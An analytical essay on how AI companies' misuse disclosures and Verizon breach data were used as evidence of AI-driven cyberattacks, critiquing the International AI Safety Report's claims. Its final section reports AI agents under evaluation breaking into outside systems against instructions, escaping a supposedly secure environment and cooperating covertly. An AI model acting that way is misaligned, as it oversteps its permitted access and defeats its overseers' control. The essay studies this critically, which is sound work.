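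| Invented figures | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Riskier accounts that exist | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk accounts banned | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Riskier accounts banned | 100 (20%) | 255 (51%) |
| Riskier accounts as a share of bans | 33% | 56% |

Anthropic changed its detection in the second half of the study period. In its November 2025 report, it wrote that it had responded to GTG-1002 by improving its classifiers, the automated filters that flag misuse, and by expanding detection to cover new patterns of attack. Guru and colleagues counter that more accounts were asking for help inside victims' networks, but those are the requests that a filter improved after GTG-1002 should catch more often. I don't think this shows that the rise was an artefact. Attackers probably did move towards riskier uses as coding agents got better,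 but we can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from that and how much came from better detection.

### What Verizon added

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches with data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders (specialists who investigate break-ins), police forces and insurance brokers. The executive summary of the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from incidents recorded between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic contributed data on 793 users it had banned to the full edition, the *2026 DBIR* (2026). This was an eleven-month version of the same dataset.

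To see whether these users were doing anything unusual, Verizon's analysts first counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So people mostly asked Claude for help with things that plenty of existing software could do. This measure misses wholly new techniques, because the catalogue doesn't contain them, and the way an attacker links familiar steps together.

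Verizon also reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts as high or critical risk. Nearly all of the accounts rated "medium risk or higher" must therefore have been medium, which makes the jump from 33% to 56% less alarming.

The most valuable part compares the techniques that banned users sought help with to the ways victims were breached. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques those users asked about for getting into a network. If AI made phishing much more effective against organisations, phishing should account for more of their breaches. In Verizon's data, phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years and was 16% in both of the last two. Verizon concludes that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate, but notes that its data leave out fraud against individuals. The number of phishing attacks could also have risen without changing phishing's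 share, if other kinds of attack grew equally fast.

Exploitation of software flaws, by contrast, accounted for 32% of the entry techniques in Anthropic's data, and it has become the most common way into the organisations that Verizon studies, at 31% of breaches. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), mentions this rise and AI's acceleration of attacks in the same sentence. But the rise has other possible causes. Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year before, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. Comparing the two companies' overall figures also doesn't trace any banned account to a particular breach.

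### What companies can't see, or have reasons to stress

AI companies can see more about victims when attackers use an agent than when they use a chatbot. When Claude runs commands inside a victim's network, for example, the network's responses pass through Anthropic's systems. The companies therefore probably know more about attacks in which AI did much of the work than about those in which it only wrote a paragraph or fixed a script.

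Company disclosures miss attackers who use open-weight models, and this matters more as those models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So an attacker willing to wait half a year can do roughly what the disclosures describe without any company watching. If cautious attackers have already switched to open-weight models, disclosures will over-represent careless ones, and a fall in bans could mean that misuse has moved elsewhere.

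The companies also have interests in what they publish. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and urges security teams to try using AI. A story about a powerful model doing alarming things and its maker catching the attackers is good publicity for both. But admitting that spies used your product to break into government agencies is embarrassing, and a company determined to sell Claude could have left out that the model tended to invent results. These interests are a reason to distrust the reports' adjectives and emphasis more than the basic facts of a case.

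### Evidence from victims and incident responders

Investigators on the victim's side can establish facts that chat logs often lack, such as whether the attacker got in and what was lost, but AI use rarely leaves them a clear trace. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a suspected China-linked group, UTA0388, was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity relied on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on "nonsensical decisions" in them, and conceded that no single clue could prove it. Volexity also published indicators. That month OpenAI disclosed overlapping ChatGPT accounts, which provide a match between a platform's records and outside evidence that is missing for GTG-1002.

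The Russian hotel Wi-Fi attacks are another example. Microsoft (2026) found compromised networks in several countries, and the security firm ReliaQuest had described part of the activity eight days earlier. The attacks are therefore well established, but AI's role in them is a little less certain. Microsoft writes that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but it also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its finding may not be wholly independent of theirs. The evidence Microsoft itself published is that one program's tidy style and full comments suggest its developer "might have" used AI.

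People outside the AI companies can also claim far more than such clues support. A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, and the school reportedly withdrew it in 2025. It's hard to see how anyone could establish that number. A ransomware victim has locked files, a ransom note and perhaps some network logs, none of which normally show whether the criminals used a chatbot. A researcher could label whole gangs as AI users and count all their attacks, but that would include every attack by a gang that had once used AI to translate an email. If Google's John Hultquist is right that every attacker now makes some use of AI, this method would put the figure at 100% today.

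## How did later editions of the Report use the disclosures?

The MIT paper gave a figure for AI's impact that nobody seems able to support. There is a similar temptation to overstate when summarising company disclosures for governments. The International AI Safety Report has summarised such disclosures twice since January 2025, and it claimed more the first time than the second.

### The first Key Update

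Between full editions, the team publishes Key Updates, shorter reports on whatever has changed most. In the first, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that AI's performance in cyber tests "is translating into real-world impacts", both good and bad.

As evidence of bad impacts, Bengio and colleagues cite 2025 reports from OpenAI (June), Google (January) and Anthropic (August). They say that state-linked and criminal groups were using AI to translate technical sources, analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, develop ways to evade detection and write code for hacking tools. The January edition gave a similar list based on users of one developer's models, so drawing on three developers is a real improvement. But all four items are uses of AI, and none shows that attacks became more common or more severe. The Anthropic report described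 something closer to an impact, the Claude Code extortion campaign, but the Key Update omits it.

The passage also draws on two public bodies. Europol, the EU's police agency, had reported that malicious language models were spreading online and lowering the barriers to crime. Europol doesn't sell AI models, which makes its report more credible, but the report dates from 2024 and can't show what changed after the January edition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI will "almost certainly" (with 95 to 100% confidence) make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027. The centre may have good grounds for this forecast, but it doesn't support a claim about what had already happened in 2025.

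Bengio and colleagues also make a causal claim. After describing AI's results in tests and competitions, they write that "as a result" defenders sometimes have only days to fix a software flaw after its disclosure. Test results can't establish that AI is the cause, since attackers could have become faster for other reasons. Four months later, the Report treated AI as a secondary factor in much the same trend.

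### February 2026: use and impact come apart

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, but say it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because causes are hard to establish. This wording fits the disclosures much better than "real-world impacts" did.

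"Strong" seems a fair description of the evidence that threat actors use AI. The sentence on state-linked groups cites four documents, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic. Microsoft's 2024 blog post, which supplied the January edition's list, is no longer among them. For criminals, Bengio and colleagues again cite Anthropic and Google, to support the claim that underground markets sell AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to less skilled people. The evidence on use is therefore broader than a year earlier, but most of it still comes from developers searching their own records.

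The section's summary describes AI's effect on the scale of attacks as an open question, but a few pages later Bengio and colleagues write that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only its exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. This later sentence has no citation of its own, and the table that follows it supports a weaker claim, so the summary is safer to quote.

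Elsewhere the Report is more cautious than the companies. Google saw a new operational phase in malware that queries a model, while the Report describes such malware as experimental and notes that AI providers can disrupt it by suspending the attacker's account. Calling it experimental is perhaps a little too cautious, given that attackers had already used PromptSteal against Ukraine. The Report also concludes that AI has mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack, citing ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as well as Google.

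### What the asterisk means

The Report marks all the company references with the asterisk it uses for AI-industry sources. The note above the 2026 reference list changes the rule slightly. Any paper now gets an asterisk if more than half of its authors work at a for-profit AI company, whereas this test previously covered only preprints and required at least half.

The asterisks cover more than the note describes, and their use is not fully consistent. The 2026 list has asterisks on reports by CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Dragos, whose main business is security. A post by Anthropic's testing team has an asterisk in the 2026 edition but not in the Key Update.

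The asterisk is best read as a warning about commercial interests. It doesn't mean that a finding is wrong, and it doesn't distinguish a company describing its own users from a security firm describing break-ins at its customers. A reference without an asterisk isn't necessarily independent. For example, a ministry that repeated the sentence on state-linked groups could cite the Report without an asterisk because the British government publishes it, but the evidence would still come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

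### Did AI cause the trends?

The 2026 edition's most detailed use of the disclosures is a table on four kinds of threat. For each, Bengio and colleagues give the trend between 2024 and 2025, quotations about attackers' use of AI, and a judgement on whether AI contributed.

| Threat | Observed trend | Judged contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely |
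| Data and credential theft | Increase | Limited, likely secondary to other factors |
| Attack development | Increase | Apparent, but likely secondary to other factors |

"Very likely" expresses confidence that AI contributed to the rise in phishing at all, while "secondary" describes how much it contributed. It can be very likely that AI contributed even if it was only a minor reason for the rise.

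Bengio and colleagues reason that phishing is clearly within AI's capabilities and that several sources report multiple attackers using AI for it in real operations. This evidence of capability and use makes it hard to doubt that AI contributes something to phishing. CrowdStrike, quoted as direct evidence, reported that attackers increasingly adopted generative AI during 2024, especially for social engineering.

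The other quotations in the row are weaker. Microsoft's 32% rise is in "identity-based attacks", which also include attempts to guess passwords. The table presents Microsoft's comment that the escalation "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI" as confirmation, but Microsoft was only raising a possibility. More attempts also don't necessarily mean more victims, and phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed in Verizon's data. The table's most confident judgement is about phishing, which is outside the section's scope and, according to the caption, included only for comparison.

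The evidence on influence operations has a different problem. The source for the trend is a US intelligence prediction that such activity will continue and grow. The quotation from OpenAI describes accounts that were "attempting" to generate content. AI probably helped people produce more material, but Bengio and colleagues report elsewhere in the same edition that AI providers found little sign of people sharing it widely.

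The row on data theft has the most impressive numbers. The security firm Zscaler found that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, and Microsoft recorded 23% more attempts to steal credentials. Microsoft and Dragos both report an 87% increase, but these figures don't confirm each other because Microsoft counted ransomware and other destructive attacks, while Dragos counted ransomware attacks on industrial organisations.

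None of those figures is about AI. The quotations that mention AI describe individual cases: an attacker who relied heavily on Claude to write malware, a program that used AI to change its behaviour while running, and a data-destroying script that a model had probably written. A few cases can't account for increases of this size, so it is reasonable to call AI's demonstrated contribution limited. But the cases are an odd choice for a row about theft. The extortion campaign, which did involve stolen data, is missing again, even though one of the quotations comes from the report that disclosed it.

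In the same row, Bengio and colleagues add that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. The table gives no source for this claim about uplift. The best support is probably Anthropic's case of the ransomware seller.

For attack development, the trend is based on Microsoft's observation, with no figure given, that attackers are turning newly disclosed flaws into working exploits faster, which leaves less time to install the fix. As evidence on AI, the security firm Check Point says in general terms that criminals use it to build malware, and Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found AI-generated content in a worm (malware that spreads by itself). Neither is about the speed of exploitation. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of skill.

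"Unknown" would have been a more accurate description of AI's contribution than "secondary". Calling AI secondary requires comparing it with the main causes, which the table doesn't list. The quotations in the last two rows show that attackers used AI and that the trends were upward, which is consistent with either a small or a fairly large contribution from AI.

All eight sources in those two rows are marked with the asterisk. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* appears in every row of the table, so a flaw in how Microsoft counts attacks could affect several of the judgements.

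### A new evidence gap

The 2026 edition acknowledges much of this. It lists an evidence gap that the January edition did not: information on attackers' adoption of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI rather than to something unrelated. Bengio and colleagues also point out that better detection can look like a rise in attacks, a problem that also affects Anthropic's study of banned accounts.

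Bengio and colleagues use "attribution" to mean deciding what caused a trend, not who carried out an attack. An investigator can often answer one question without the other. Google saw that AI was running exploit_agent's attacks but couldn't name the group behind them. Police might identify the gang that hacked a hospital but not know whether the gang would have hit fewer hospitals without AI. Getting better at identifying attackers therefore wouldn't close this gap.

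In a box on why biological and chemical risks are hard to assess, the 2026 edition says, without a citation, that relevant data "is also often classified", particularly on how states use AI. The section on cyberattacks has no equivalent remark, so quoting this one as the Report's view of cyber evidence would be a mistake. Data on cyberattacks may well be classified too, because intelligence agencies track state-linked groups and don't publish everything they find. But classified files would probably reveal more about who used AI than about whether AI caused a trend.

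### The 80 to 90% claim and autonomous attacks

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, a cutoff just late enough to include Anthropic's GTG-1002 report. In the body of the section, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer" reported an attacker using its models to automate 80–90% "of the effort involved in an intrusion".

The Report presents this as a company's claim but changes its meaning. Anthropic's figure was a share of "tactical operations", not of effort. Effort would naturally include building the attack system, which people did, so the new wording makes AI's share sound larger than Anthropic's account supports. Anthropic was also describing a whole campaign, not a single intrusion. The section omits the objections that security researchers had already raised.

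The summary at the head of the section states that at least one real incident "has involved the use of semi-autonomous cyber capabilities", with people intervening only at critical decisions. It omits the percentage, which is an improvement, but it also omits the developer as the source, so one company's account now reads as an established fact. Many officials will read only the summary.

The same part of the summary states that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, which was accurate at the time. It also states that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously", which is a stronger claim, since attackers might have carried one out unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues support this second claim with research in which AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

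Both statements are now out of date. Google's disclosure of exploit_agent in November 2026 is the kind of report that was missing in February. The claim about capability had already been undermined that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, stressed in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that this happened in a real system and not a laboratory. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents at Anthropic had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure internal environment. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated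 cyberattacks".

These incidents show what AI agents can do, but they shouldn't be counted as threat actors' use of AI, because the agents were acting against instructions and not for an attacker.

The Report's own series was slower to catch up. *First key update* (2025), a web page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated in June 2026, lists two Key Updates since January 2025. The second, from November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025, *Second Key Update*). Both came out before the February edition, so neither could revise it.
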